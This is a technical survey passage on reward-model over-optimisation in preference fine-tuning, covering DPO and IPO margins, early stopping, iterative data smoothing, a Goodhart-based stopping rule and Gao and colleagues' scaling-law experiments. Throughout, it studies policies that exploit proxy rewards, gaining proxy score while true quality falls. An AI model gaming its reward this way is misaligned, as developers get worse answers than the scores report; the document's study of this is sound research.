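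For two answers, the optimum has a simple form. If $y_1$ wins a fraction $p$ of the comparisons, the best margin is $(2p-1)/(2\beta)$ for IPO and $\log\frac{p}{1-p}/\beta$ for DPO:

| Share of comparisons won | Best margin, IPO | Best margin, DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.8 | 0.30/β | 1.39/β |
| 0.99 | 0.49/β | 4.60/β |
| 1 | 0.50/β | infinite |

Raising a preference probability from 99% to 100% barely changes the margin IPO aims for, but it takes DPO's from finite to infinite. In the three-answer test, IPO stayed close to the reference policy when β was large, as intended.

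For a single unanimous pair, stopping DPO early can give exactly the same policy as IPO. The run must stop when βΔ reaches IPO's target of 0.5, where DPO's implied chance of a win is 62%. With many pairs, the two methods give different policies, because the pairs reach the target at different times and the run has only one stopping time.

However, IPO caps how confident the policy can become without regard to how many comparisons there are. An answer that wins its only comparison has the same target as one that wins 100 out of 100. Azar and colleagues tested IPO only on toy problems with three or four answers, and Rafailov and colleagues (2024) later found over-optimisation in IPO as well.

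To restore the buffer, Fisch and colleagues trained a policy so that its implied reward gaps matched the finite gaps of a separate reward model. This performed about as well as DPO and IPO on unbiased preference data, and significantly better than both on biased data. The result partly supports the idea that DPO loses something useful when it drops the reward model, though a separate reward model can differ from the implicit one in more ways than how tightly it fits the data.

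### One step of reward learning

Early stopping does make the learned rewards depend on the amount of evidence. Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, prove this for a reward model that stores a separate number for each answer. If all rewards start equal, then after one gradient step each answer's reward is proportional to its wins minus its losses. This is because the model initially gives both answers in every comparison an equal chance of winning, so each comparison raises the winner's reward and lowers the loser's by the same amount, whichever answers are compared.

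Suppose A beats C in 60 of 100 comparisons, and B beats A in the only comparison that involves B:

| Answer | Wins | Losses | Reward after one step (in units) | Reward with full maximum likelihood |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60 | 41 | +19 | 0 |
| B | 1 | 0 | +1 | infinite |
| C | 40 | 60 | −20 | −0.41 |

The last column sets A's reward to zero, since only the gaps between rewards matter. Full maximum likelihood gets the gap between A and C right, at log(60/40) or 0.41, but it makes B's reward infinitely higher than both because of one judgement. A policy that maximises this reward will always give B. After one step, B's reward is barely above zero and A's is much higher.

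The range between these extremes matters more in practice. With small steps and the loss averaged over the 101 comparisons, the gap between A and C reaches 0.39, nearly its final value, by ηT = 10. B is then still about 0.12 behind A. B catches up only at about ηT = 25 and takes until about 1,500 to lead by 3. The reward model therefore learns almost everything it can from the 100 comparisons well before the single comparison outweighs them, which leaves a fairly wide window for stopping.

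Zhu and colleagues also prove that more data need not make full maximum likelihood less likely to fail. They construct a problem with three answers whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Nearly all of the $n$ comparisons are between the first two answers, and on average one is between the first and the third. The probability of exactly one such comparison is at least 0.36, and the third answer is then preferred with probability at least 0.26. Both happen with probability at least 0.09. In that case the fitted reward model puts the third answer infinitely far ahead, and the policy that maximises this reward earns a true reward of 0 instead of 1. The 0.09 bound holds however large $n$ is, because the third answer becomes rarer as the dataset grows. Zhu and colleagues note that with many such rare answers, the probability that at least one causes this failure approaches 1.

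They present the one-step theorem as a reason why the common practice of training reward models for a single pass works well. The theorem fits this practice only approximately, because a pass consists of many steps and the wins-minus-losses rule holds only while the model's predictions stay close to even odds.

### Iterative data smoothing

Zhu and colleagues point out that after one step the rewards may still be far from the truth, even for answers with plenty of comparisons. Their method, iterative data smoothing, is meant to keep improving the rewards for these answers without changing the others. After each pass through the data, the algorithm updates the labels as well as the model. Each label starts as 1 for the answer that won, then moves part of the way towards the model's prediction. If the model gives the winner a 60% chance of winning, and labels move 70% of the way, the new label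 is 0.3 × 1 + 0.7 × 0.6 = 0.72.

The method depends on whether the rewards or the labels change faster. When two answers have been compared many times, their rewards reach the right values before the labels have moved much. With only a few comparisons, the rewards hardly move, so the model keeps predicting even odds and the labels drift towards one half, leaving little to learn from them.

The algorithm still needs early stopping. Zhu and colleagues prove that if it runs until nothing changes, all the rewards are equal and the model has lost everything it learned. Their guarantee holds only if training runs long enough for the rewards to settle but stops before the labels change much. They also devised a version with a better limit, but it overfitted and performed worse in preliminary experiments.

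Their main experiment with language models used Anthropic's dataset of comparisons for helpfulness and harmlessness. A reward model with 6 billion parameters served as the ground truth and relabelled the comparisons. They then trained reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters on these labels, and used PPO to train a small policy against each. With standard training, the reward models began to overfit after one or two passes through the data, while with smoothing their loss on unseen comparisons kept falling.

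For both methods, the experimenters picked the reward model checkpoint with the lowest loss on held-out comparisons, so the standard reward models had already benefited from early stopping. Policies trained against them still began to over-optimise within a few thousand steps, while the true reward kept growing for policies trained against the smoothed models. On a second dataset, of summaries, the two kinds of reward model had similar loss and accuracy, but the resulting policies differed clearly in true reward. Choosing the best reward model checkpoint was therefore not enough to prevent over-optimisation, and held-out loss was a poor predictor of its extent. The policy had only 125 million parameters and the KL penalty was very weak, so the size of the effect may not carry over to larger systems.

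### From separate answers to shared features

The one-step theorem distinguishes answers by how often they appear, but in a typical preference dataset almost every answer appears once. One step then gives every winner +1 and every loser −1, and the theorem provides no reason to trust some of these more than others. If early stopping helps with real data, it must be because answers share features.

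The simplest reward model with shared features is a weighted sum of those features. The reward gap between two answers is then a weighted sum of the differences in their features, and fitting the Bradley-Terry model becomes ordinary logistic regression. Ali and colleagues had left this case open, and Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) analyse it in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*. They assume noisy labels and at least as many features as examples. Some choice of weights then fits every training label, including the wrong ones.

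The problem Azar and colleagues describe also arises for the whole dataset. Gradient descent makes the weights grow without limit, and Wu and colleagues prove that the expected loss on new examples does too, while the predicted probabilities stay wrong by at least a fixed amount. With a well-chosen stopping time, the loss approaches its best possible value and the error in the probabilities shrinks to zero as the dataset grows. In a simulation with 1,000 examples and 2,000 features, the loss and the error rate on new examples were both close to their best possible values partway through training, then got worse as the model came to fit every label.

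Rescaling the weights at the end of training does not repair the damage. Wu and colleagues show that, for a broad class of these problems, any model that fits all the training labels has an excess error rate of at least a constant divided by $\sqrt{\log n}$. A dataset of 1,000 examples would have to grow to a trillion to halve that bound. The number of examples the early-stopped model needs grows only polynomially with the accuracy required.

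Early stopping also corresponds to an explicit penalty, though more loosely than in least squares. Stopping after $T$ steps of size $\eta$ gives weights within 45 degrees of those from a squared-length penalty of strength $1/(\eta T)$, and the ratio of the two weight vectors' lengths is between 0.585 and 3.415.

The right stopping time in these theorems depends on the true weights, which training is meant to estimate. In one theorem, training should end when the training loss falls to the level those weights would achieve. If judges picked the better answer in 75% of cases for every pair, that level would be about 0.56, compared with 0.69 at the start. Any further reduction comes at least partly from fitting noise. A developer does not know the true weights, so Wu and colleagues describe their result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, not as a practical algorithm.

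Im and Li (2024), in *On the Generalization of Preference Learning with DPO*, work out how DPO itself changes margins when answers are single tokens and the model's internal representation of each prompt stays fixed. Each training pair changes the margin of every other pair, seen or unseen, in proportion to how similar their prompts' representations are. Pairs that share a pattern therefore reinforce it together, while an oddity in one pair is reinforced only by that pair. This combined influence is the natural replacement for a count of an answer's wins and losses, and it suggests that early stopping favours common patterns over rare ones.

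Common patterns in preference data, such as a bias towards longer answers, can also be wrong, and the model learns these early in training too. Zhu and colleagues say that their analysis concerns the variance of preference data, and that bias may also contribute to over-optimisation. The argument from scarce data gives no reason to expect early stopping to remove such a bias.

In a follow-up, *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, Im and Li (2025) study short runs of DPO, IPO and a related method when some labels are flipped. They cite estimates that more than 25% of the labels in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data are noise. They prove that a short run still orders almost all new pairs correctly if the prompts form two well-separated clusters and there is enough data. The amount needed grows at least as fast as $1/(1-2\epsilon)^2$, where $\epsilon$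 is the share of flipped labels, so a run with 40% of its labels flipped needs about 25 times as much data as a run with none.

They tested this by training Llama-3.1-8B to answer yes or no to statements about its own attitudes, with up to half the labels flipped. Accuracy held at higher rates of flipping when an attitude's two kinds of statement were further apart in the model's representation. These results show that a short run can be enough when the task is easy, but not that a longer run would have been worse, because the theory sets no lower bound on the error of longer training.

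*Statistical Learning Theory for Direct Preference Optimization* (Wills, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives error bounds for DPO under more general conditions, but these do not cover the case that worried Azar and colleagues. The paper confirms that the best-fitting gap is infinite when a preference is certain, then assumes that almost no preference is certain. Its bounds for finite datasets apply to models whose scores have a fixed cap, which is another explicit way to keep the gaps finite. The paper also cautions that ordering pairs correctly does not guarantee better answers, since both answers in a pair can lose probability while the margin between them grows.

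### The cost for good answers

This mechanism holds back good answers as well as bad ones that won by luck. In the example with A, B and C, the only direct evidence about B is that it beat A. If B is the better answer, a reward model stopped early will lead the policy to neglect it, and only more comparisons can correct this.

Stopping very early also makes an answer's score depend on how often it was compared, as well as on how good it is. An answer that wins 600 of 1,000 comparisons scores +200 after one step, while an answer that wins 90 of 100 scores only +80. If they faced similar opponents, the second is clearly better, and 100 comparisons are enough to show it. The number of comparisons usually reflects how the dataset was built and has no bearing on quality. When answers share features, a model stopped very early can similarly learn a common, mildly useful pattern and miss a rarer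 one that matters more.

There is a further reason to keep training with DPO. Yang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Conditional Equivalence of DPO and RLHF*, point out that its loss measures improvement over the reference policy, so the loss can fall while the policy still favours the rejected answer. Suppose the reference policy gives the rejected answer a log-probability 20 higher than the preferred one, which is possible for answers of several hundred tokens. The margin must then exceed 20 before the policy favours the preferred answer. For a single pair with β = 0.1, the equation for the margin shows that DPO reaches 20 at ηT = 420, about seven times as long as it takes to reach 5. IPO would never reach 20 at this β, because its target is 5.

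Yang and colleagues say such policies are prone to getting trapped, because DPO's gradient weakens as the margin grows. But for a pair with consistent labels, the gradient never reaches zero, so longer training eventually makes the preferred answer more likely than the rejected one. Stopping at a margin of 5 leaves the rejected answer more than three million times as likely as the preferred one.

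## A stopping rule with a guarantee, and cases where stopping cannot help

More comparisons would correct the errors that come from scarce data, but a reward model can also be wrong in ways that more data of the same kind would not fix. A developer needs some independent idea of how wrong the model could be to guard against those errors. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) shows that an upper limit on the angle between the proxy reward and the true reward is enough to calculate a safe stopping point. Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target.

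### Policies as points and rewards as directions

Like Müller and Cayci's proof, the argument describes a policy by how often it takes each action in each state:

$$d^{\pi}(s,a)=\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\,P(s_t=s,\,a_t=a)$$

Here γ is a number below 1 that gives later steps less weight. The frequencies are the coordinates of the policy in a space with one axis for each state-action pair. Because expected reward is linear in the frequencies, a reward function corresponds to a direction in this space, and policies further along that direction have higher expected reward.

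The possible policies fill a polytope, the many-dimensional counterpart of a polygon. Its corners are policies that always take the same action in a given state. Some parts of a reward function, such as a constant added to every reward, do not affect which policy is better. Karwowski and colleagues remove these parts by projecting each reward function onto the space the polytope occupies, and then measure the angle between two projected rewards. An angle of 0 means that the two rewards rank all policies in the same order. For a single prompt with a list of possible answers, the cosine of the angle is the correlation between the two rewards, weighting every answer equally.

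Inside the polytope, the fastest way to raise the proxy reward is to move straight along the proxy's direction. If the angle between that direction and the true reward's is below 90 degrees, the true reward rises too. Eventually the path reaches a boundary, where the probability of some action has dropped to zero. The path then bends to follow the boundary, and its new direction may lead away from the true reward. The path can bend many times, and Karwowski and colleagues prove that the gain in proxy reward per unit of distance never increases from one segment to the next. The path therefore turns further and further from the proxy's direction, which is why the true reward is more likely to fall late in training.

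Suppose a policy starts by giving answers A, B and C equally often, and the proxy scores them 0, 1 and 2. Training first moves probability from A to C until A has none left, then from B to C. The table follows two possible true rewards, each at an angle of 41 degrees to the proxy:

| | Start | Boundary | End |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probabilities of A, B and C | 1/3, 1/3, 1/3 | 0, 1/3, 2/3 | 0, 0, 1 |
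| Proxy reward | 1.00 | 1.67 | 2.00 |
| True reward if A, B and C are worth 0, 1 and 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.87 | 0.80 |
| True reward if A, B and C are worth 0.2, 0 and 1 | 0.40 | 0.67 | 1.00 |

Stopping at the boundary gains 0.07 in one case and loses 0.33 in the other. As in the earlier three-answer example, we cannot tell from the proxy reward which case applies.

### The rule

Suppose the developer knows that the angle between the two rewards is at most θ (here an angle, not the policy's parameters). Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected proxy reward of a policy and $R$ the projected proxy reward. The rule is to stop at the first policy $\pi_i$ for which

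$$\frac{J(\pi_{i+1})-J(\pi_i)}{\lVert d^{\pi_{i+1}}-d^{\pi_i}\rVert} < \sin(\theta)\,\lVert R\rVert$$

The left side is the proxy gain per unit of distance moved. This equals the length of $R$ for a step along the proxy's direction, and cos(α) times that length for a step at an angle α to it. The rule therefore ends training when cos(α) is less than sin(θ), that is, when α + θ exceeds 90 degrees.

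With θ = 30 degrees, sin(θ) is one half. Training stops once a step gains less than half as much proxy reward per unit of distance as a step straight along the proxy would, which happens when the path has turned more than 60 degrees from the proxy direction. In the example with A, B and C, the second segment is at exactly 60 degrees, so training continues. This is safe because every true reward within 30 degrees of the proxy ranks C at least as high as B. With θ = 41 degrees, the threshold rises to 0.66 and training stops at the boundary.

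The true reward could point in any direction within θ of the proxy. The candidate furthest from the direction of the path is at an angle of α + θ to it. While that angle is no more than 90 degrees, the next step cannot lower any candidate, so stopping would give up a safe gain. Beyond 90 degrees, the next step lowers at least one. This is the sense in which Karwowski and colleagues call the rule optimal in the worst case. In the example, stopping at the boundary improves both true rewards by 0.27. Continuing to the end improves one by 0.60 but the other by only 0.20, so stopping at the boundary gives the better worst case.

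The inequality above follows the paper's formal result, Corollary 1. The paper's pseudocode reverses it, both in the preprint and in the conference version by Karwowski, Hayman and colleagues (2024). For any θ below 90 degrees, that pseudocode would stop before its first step, when the proxy gain is highest.

If θ is larger than necessary, or if the gain per unit of distance sometimes recovers after falling, the rule may stop too soon, but the true reward still never falls. If θ is too small, there is no guarantee, and the policy may over-optimise as badly as it would without the rule.

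### What the guarantee costs

Karwowski and colleagues tested the rule in small simulated environments, including grids of up to 14 by 14 squares and random networks of up to 512 states. For each environment they drew a true reward and a second, unrelated reward, then mixed the two in different proportions to make proxies of varying accuracy. They trained policies on each proxy at increasing optimisation strength. The true reward rose and then fell in 19.3% of 30,400 cases, but it never fell when they used the stopping rule.

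On average, the rule lost a substantial share of the true reward compared with full training: about 10% in random networks, 20% in tree-shaped environments, 30% in ordinary grids and 44% in grids with a cliff to avoid. Results varied widely between runs. In random networks the median loss was close to zero, but in every type of environment at least one run lost practically all of its reward. Other runs gained reward, by as much as 62%.

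Some loss was to be expected, since in four cases out of five there was no fall to prevent. But even when over-optimisation occurred, the rule probably lost more reward than it preserved in most cases. Karwowski and colleagues fitted a line relating the reward lost by stopping to the size of the fall that stopping prevented. On that line, the rule breaks even when the fall is about 21% of the range between the worst and best policies, and small falls were much more common than large ones.

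They also prove that, for a true reward of length 1, the stopped policy falls short of the best one by at most the polytope's diameter minus the product of cos(θ) and the distance travelled. This limit can be loose. In the example with A, B and C, it is 1.06, while the larger of the two actual shortfalls is 0.45.

One way to give up less reward is to search all policies, instead of only those on a single training path, for the one with the best worst-case reward. Karwowski and colleagues derive an objective for this. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026) develops a related method that trains a classifier to estimate how the policy's frequencies have changed, then trains the policy against the worst-case reward.

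The developer can also treat the threshold as a signal to collect more feedback. They pause training, use new judgements to improve the proxy and reduce θ, and then continue until the rule triggers another pause. Karwowski and colleagues prove that this procedure ends at the best policy for the true reward, provided that each new θ is a valid upper limit and that the limits shrink towards zero. This seems the more promising use of the rule for preference fine-tuning, because the loss from stopping is temporary.

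### Whether anyone can know the angle

The forum post that introduced the paper, also titled *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, drew several objections. One commenter guessed that the rule would stop "so early as to be useless". If the proxy rewards a video game character for moving right, a reward for falling into a pit would also rise at first, because a character that moves right reaches the pit sooner than one that moves at random. The pit reward would fall once the character learned to jump over the first pit, so training would have to stop before then to rule out any such reversal. Someone pointed out in reply that a limit on the angle excludes rewards this different from the proxy, but conceded that how to get such a limit is "a pretty big question".

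Another commenter, John Wentworth, argued that the angle does not capture the central problem. In the standard examples of Goodhart's law, the proxy is accurate in familiar situations and then fails completely in new ones. For example, a bounty on dead snakes works until people start farming snakes. One of the paper's authors replied that the angle gives all states and actions equal weight, whereas two rewards often seem close only because they agree on the behaviour people have seen so far.

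The earlier example with an exploitative answer, where the proxy scores were 0, 1 and 2 but the true rewards were 0, 1 and 0, shows how much the weighting of answers matters. If the three answers count equally, the correlation between the two rewards is zero and the angle is 90 degrees. The rule then stops the natural gradient before its first step, with a true reward of 0.19. If each answer counts in proportion to how often the reference policy gives it, the correlation is 0.89 and the angle is 27 degrees. A developer who estimated the angle from sampled answers would get something close to 27 degrees. The rule would then never stop training, so the true reward would eventually fall to zero. With either angle, the rule misses the best stopping point, which lies between these two extremes and has a true reward of 0.515.

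Language models pose further problems. The table of frequencies would be far too large to write down, because it would need an entry for every possible text. Karwowski and colleagues suggest estimating frequencies from samples but warn that this may take a lot of computation and be noisy. Their simulated policies began by choosing actions at random, well inside the polytope, whereas a language model starts close to the boundary because it gives almost every possible next token a probability near zero. The straight first segment, on which the rule always allows training, could therefore be very short. Karwowski and colleagues advise using the rule where avoiding over-optimisation matters more than performance.

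### When the error is random noise

The rule guards against the worst candidate for the true reward, but Karwowski and colleagues note that most other candidates would keep rising if training continued. The simplest case in which stopping early cannot help is a proxy that equals the true reward plus random noise.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, work this case out. Let $X$ be the true reward of an answer and $Z$ an independent error, both normally distributed. Among answers with a proxy score of $u$, the average true reward is

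$$\mathbb{E}[X\mid X+Z=u]=\mathbb{E}[X]+\frac{\text{Var}(X)}{\text{Var}(X)+\text{Var}(Z)}\,\big(u-\mathbb{E}[X]-\mathbb{E}[Z]\big)$$

If the proxy's error and the true reward have equal variance, half of every extra point of proxy reward is a gain in true reward. If the error has nine times the variance of the true reward, only a tenth is. The proxy overstates the improvement, an effect known as regressional Goodhart, but more optimisation always increases the true reward.

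The same is true of a policy trained by natural gradient, which here multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta T(X+Z)}$. For normal distributions, this raises the average true reward by $\eta T\,\text{Var}(X)$ and the average error by $\eta T\,\text{Var}(Z)$. The true reward therefore rises linearly with training time and never peaks, however noisy the reward model is. Stopping early saves compute and limits other side effects of moving far from the reference policy, but it lowers the true reward.

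Correlation between the error and the true reward does not by itself create a peak. Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, consider a true reward with variance $a$ and an error with variance $b$, both normal with mean zero and with covariance $c$ between them. When only answers with a proxy score above a high cut-off $m$ remain, their average true reward is close to

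$$\frac{a+c}{a+b+2c}\,m$$

If the true reward varies more than the error, this always rises with the cut-off. If the error varies more and tends to be high where the true reward is low, $a+c$ can be negative. The true reward then falls from the start, so the best policy is the reference policy and training should not begin. Stopping partway is not the best choice in either case.

Majka and El-Mhamdi also show that, among the highest-scoring answers, the correlation between proxy and true reward shrinks towards zero even while the average true reward keeps rising. A developer who finds that the reward model can no longer rank these answers therefore can't conclude from this alone that training has gone too far.

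Gao and colleagues saw the gold reward peak and then fall in their experiments, so they inferred that this kind of noise could not be the whole explanation. They attribute the fall mainly to answers unlike those in the reward model's training data.

### Heavy-tailed errors

A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of extreme values shrinks more slowly than any exponential, as with financial returns. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that if the reference policy's proxy rewards are heavy-tailed, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average proxy reward with an arbitrarily small KL divergence from the reference policy.

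One such policy raises the total probability of all answers scoring above a high threshold $t$ to $k/t$, for some constant $k$. This adds at least about $k$ to the average proxy reward. The KL divergence is roughly $\frac{k}{t}\log\frac{1}{P(\text{score}>t)}$, which goes to zero as $t$ grows, because in a heavy-tailed distribution the logarithm grows more slowly than $t$.

For example, suppose that a score exceeds $t$ with probability $1/t^3$, for any $t$ above 1. Raising the total probability of answers that score above 1,000 to 1% increases the average proxy reward by 15, at a KL divergence of 0.15. Raising the total probability of answers that score above 100,000 to 0.01% produces the same increase, at a KL divergence of only 0.0024. If the scores were normally distributed with the same variance, an increase of 15 would require a KL divergence of at least 150.

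The policy in this example behaves like the reference policy 99.99% of the time. If the high scores are errors and the true reward is not itself heavy-tailed, the policy is essentially no better than the reference. Kwa and colleagues call this catastrophic Goodhart.

When rewards have heavy tails, a KL penalty gives no protection at any β, because the average of exp(reward/β) is infinite and the penalised objective has no optimum. In the idealised setting, stopping early does not help either, because the natural gradient's factor $e^{\eta T r}$ also has an infinite average after any amount of training. A real language model has a finite set of possible answers, so this average is finite, but a few extreme answers can still dominate it.

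Real training may avoid this because it learns only from sampled answers, which are unlikely to include the rarest, most extreme ones. Kwa and colleagues also point out that catastrophic policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that which kind a training run finds depends on how the run proceeds.

Selecting less strictly can still protect against heavy-tailed errors when the method simply picks high-scoring answers, as best-of-n does. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) studies errors that follow a power law with a heavier tail than the true reward. As a rough guide, it suggests keeping at least a fraction $\sqrt{1/\rho^2-1}$ of the candidates, where ρ is the correlation between the proxy and the true reward. This is about the top half for a correlation of 0.9 and the top 14% for 0.99, which is comparable to best-of-7.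 Safely choosing the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995.

In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) study proxy rewards whose tails are heavy but lighter than a power law. They prove that the proxy reward under best-of-n then grows no faster than a power of log n. They also prove that limiting the Rényi divergence, which penalises large increases in an answer's probability more heavily than the KL divergence does, keeps the proxy reward bounded. Neither result guarantees that true quality improves.

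It is unclear whether reward models have heavy-tailed errors in practice. Kwa and colleagues examined two open reward models, scoring tens of thousands of random token sequences and answers from Llama 2 7B Chat. Most of the score distributions looked close to normal, and the one ambiguous case involved random tokens. They also searched for sequences with unusually high scores, but the best one they found was so improbable that using it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13, and would raise the average reward by only about 0.02. Zhang and colleagues agree that common open reward models often look light-tailed on ordinary prompts, and they had to make the tails heavier artificially for one experiment.

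### Errors that depend on true quality

If reward models have light tails, over-optimisation is harder to explain. Kwa and colleagues prove that when the error and the true reward are independent and light-tailed, and the true reward has no upper limit, the optimal policy's true reward grows without bound as β goes to zero. They think the fall that Gao and colleagues saw most likely happened because the error and the true reward are not independent, since the answers that the reward model overrates the most may also tend to be bad. They do not rule out that OpenAI's reward models had heavier tails than the open ones.

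One of their examples shows how little the error has to depend on the true reward for this to happen. Suppose the true reward is normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. The proxy is exact for answers with a true reward above 1 or below −1, but for the mediocre answers in between it has a normally distributed error with mean 0 and variance 4. The proxy is right on average at every level of quality, and its errors are light-tailed. But a very high proxy score almost always belongs to a mediocre answer with a large positive error, because truly excellent answers are rarer.

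Selecting answers with a proxy score above 1 gives an average true reward of about 0.74. Raising the cut-off to 3 lowers the average to about 0.34, and it stays below 1 even at much higher cut-offs. In this example, moderate selection is better than strict selection, even though the proxy is unbiased and has no heavy tails.

Whether stopping early helps depends on the kind of error in the proxy. If the error is independent and normally distributed, stopping early only reduces true reward. It can help when overrated answers become more common among the highest-scoring answers, but how much depends on how the errors relate to true quality.

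## Experiments with a known true reward

Theory alone cannot show which kinds of error real reward models make. Researchers need to measure true quality repeatedly during optimisation, and paying people to judge it each time would be too expensive. In 2022, Gao and colleagues instead used a second, larger reward model to supply the gold reward. Most later experiments on over-optimisation use the same design.

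### A reward model in place of people

The gold reward model had 6 billion parameters and came from InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. Gao and colleagues used it to score 100,000 pairs of answers and marked the higher-scoring answer in each pair as preferred. They trained proxy reward models with 3 million to 3 billion parameters on 90% of the pairs and kept the rest for validation. They then used PPO or best-of-n to optimise a policy, usually with 1.2 billion parameters, against each proxy. PPO had no KL penalty except in one set of runs. They shifted the scores so that the starting policy averaged zero, and scaled the gold scores to have a variance of 1.

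One prompt was the riddle "What is full of holes but still holds water?" With n = 10 and a proxy of 12 million parameters, best-of-n chose "A sponge", which had a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. With n = 100, it chose an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. The gold score for a single prompt does not change smoothly with n, however. With n = 30,000, best-of-n chose an answer about potholes, and the gold score rose to 0.55.

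The gold reward is true only because the experiment defines it that way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people want. They add that reward models may resemble one another more than they resemble people, so the results might not carry over to human judgements.

### The shape of the curve

With both methods, gold reward first rose and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Let $d$ be the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy. Gao and colleagues found that two simple formulas fit the gold reward well:

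$$R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d\,(a - b\log d), \qquad R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d\,(a - b\,d)$$

The coefficients $a$ and $b$ differ between the two methods and between reward models. Roughly, $a$ determines how steeply gold reward rises at first, and $b$ determines how soon the proxy's errors offset that gain.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula after seeing results up to n = 1,000 (a KL divergence of about 6), and it then predicted the results up to n = 60,000 (about 10). Their formula for reinforcement learning cannot be right very close to zero KL divergence, where its slope is infinite, but the alternatives they tried fitted or extrapolated less well.

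Each curve peaks where its derivative is zero. For best-of-n the derivative is $a - 2bd$, so the peak is at

$$d = \frac{a}{2b}, \quad\text{where the gold reward is } \frac{a^2}{4b}.$$

For reinforcement learning the derivative is $a - b - b\log d$, so the peak is at

$$d = e^{a/b-1}, \quad\text{where the gold reward is } b\,e^{a/b-1}.$$

Some made-up coefficients illustrate the formulas. With $a = 1$ and $b = 0.25$, the gold reward for best-of-n peaks at 1, where $d = 2$ and the KL divergence is 4. The KL divergence of best-of-n is $\log n - (n-1)/n$, so the peak is at an $n$ of about 150. With $a = 0.6$ and $b = 0.2$, the gold reward for reinforcement learning peaks at about 1.48, where $d$ is about 7.4 and the KL divergence is about 55.

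The cost of missing the peak does not depend on the coefficients. If $x$ is the distance $d$ divided by its value at the peak, the share of the peak gold reward that remains is $x(2-x)$ for best-of-n and $x(1-\log x)$ for reinforcement learning:

| $d$ relative to the peak | KL relative to the peak | Share kept, best-of-n | Share kept, reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 75% | 85% |
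| 0.71 | 0.5 | 91% | 95% |
| 1 | 1 | 100% | 100% |
| 1.41 | 2 | 83% | 92% |
| 2 | 4 | 0% | 61% |
| 3 | 9 | −300% | −30% |

Both curves are fairly flat near the top, so the stopping point only has to be roughly right. In the PPO runs without a penalty, the KL divergence grew roughly with the square of the number of steps, so $d$ grew roughly in proportion to the steps and the first column can be read as training time. Stopping at half the ideal number of steps loses 15% of the possible gain. Training for twice the ideal number loses 39%, and training for three times the ideal number leaves the model worse than when it started. A developer who knows the right stopping time only to within a factor of two is therefore better off stopping too early than too late.

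With best-of-n, it is hard to overshoot far enough to lose the gain, although the method looks more dangerous in the table. In the example above, the gain would vanish at a KL divergence of 16, which requires about 24 million samples per prompt.

### What moves the peak

For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues could use the same $a$ for proxy reward models of every size, while $b$ fell smoothly as the models got larger. Because $b$ appears in an exponent, small changes in it move the peak a long way. With $a$ = 0.6, lowering $b$ from 0.2 to 0.15 raises the KL divergence at the peak from 55 to about 400 and doubles the gold reward there. A KL limit that suits one reward model could therefore be far too tight or too loose for another.

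Policy size mattered much less. A policy with 6 billion parameters gained less than the one with 1.2 billion because it started out better, but its gold reward peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The gap between proxy and gold reward was also nearly the same.

Training reward models on more comparisons raised the gold reward and reduced over-optimisation, though those trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did hardly better than chance. Near this threshold, reward models needed more data rather than longer training. Four passes through the same 2,000 comparisons led to the same gold reward as one pass, while a single pass through 8,000 led to a much higher gold reward.

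Gao and colleagues also suspected that two reward models with the same validation loss would be equally robust to optimisation, whatever mix of model size and data had produced that loss, and they found weak evidence for this. In the summarisation experiment by Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, however, two kinds of reward model with similar loss led to clearly different policies, which counts against the hypothesis.

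### What the KL penalty did

In the remaining set of runs, Gao and colleagues added a KL penalty and varied its strength, using a policy and a proxy with 1.2 billion parameters each. A stronger penalty made a run settle at a smaller KL divergence, but runs with a penalty followed the same curve of gold reward against KL divergence as runs without one. The penalty therefore did not raise the peak gold reward, and a developer could get the same result by training without a penalty and stopping at the same KL divergence.

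This is weaker than the exact equivalence in the idealised setting, where the two policies are identical. Here, at equal KL divergence, the penalised runs had a higher proxy reward but no higher gold reward, so the gap between the two scores was larger.

A likely reason is that PPO without a penalty falls short of the highest proxy reward possible at its distance from the starting model. A penalised run gets closer to that maximum because it keeps training while the penalty stops it from moving further away. In this experiment, the additional proxy reward brought no gain in true reward. Gao and colleagues left the penalty out of all their other runs because it widened the gap between proxy and true reward.

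When Gao and colleagues presented the work on a forum, one reader called it "pretty shocking" that such different training processes should yield policies that the gold model scored the same. The reader argued that this equivalence ought to break down for a large proxy trained on plenty of data, because such a proxy would nearly match the gold model and extra proxy reward at the same KL divergence would be a real gain. A co-author replied that they had no great answer, but guessed that runs with a strong penalty need many more steps to reach a given KL divergence, and that the policy exploits the proxy further during those steps. If so, the effect might disappear once reward models are good enough.

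Another reader asked whether anyone had quantified the equivalence, which is hard to judge by eye. The paper gives no figure for how closely the curves agree and presents only one plot, for a single combination of policy and proxy. According to the paper, the result "could be particularly sensitive to hyperparameters". When asked about this on the forum, the author said that some other settings had not produced the same behaviour, although it had appeared again in other environments. The finding is therefore best read as showing that the equivalence can occur, as it did under one well-documented set of conditions.

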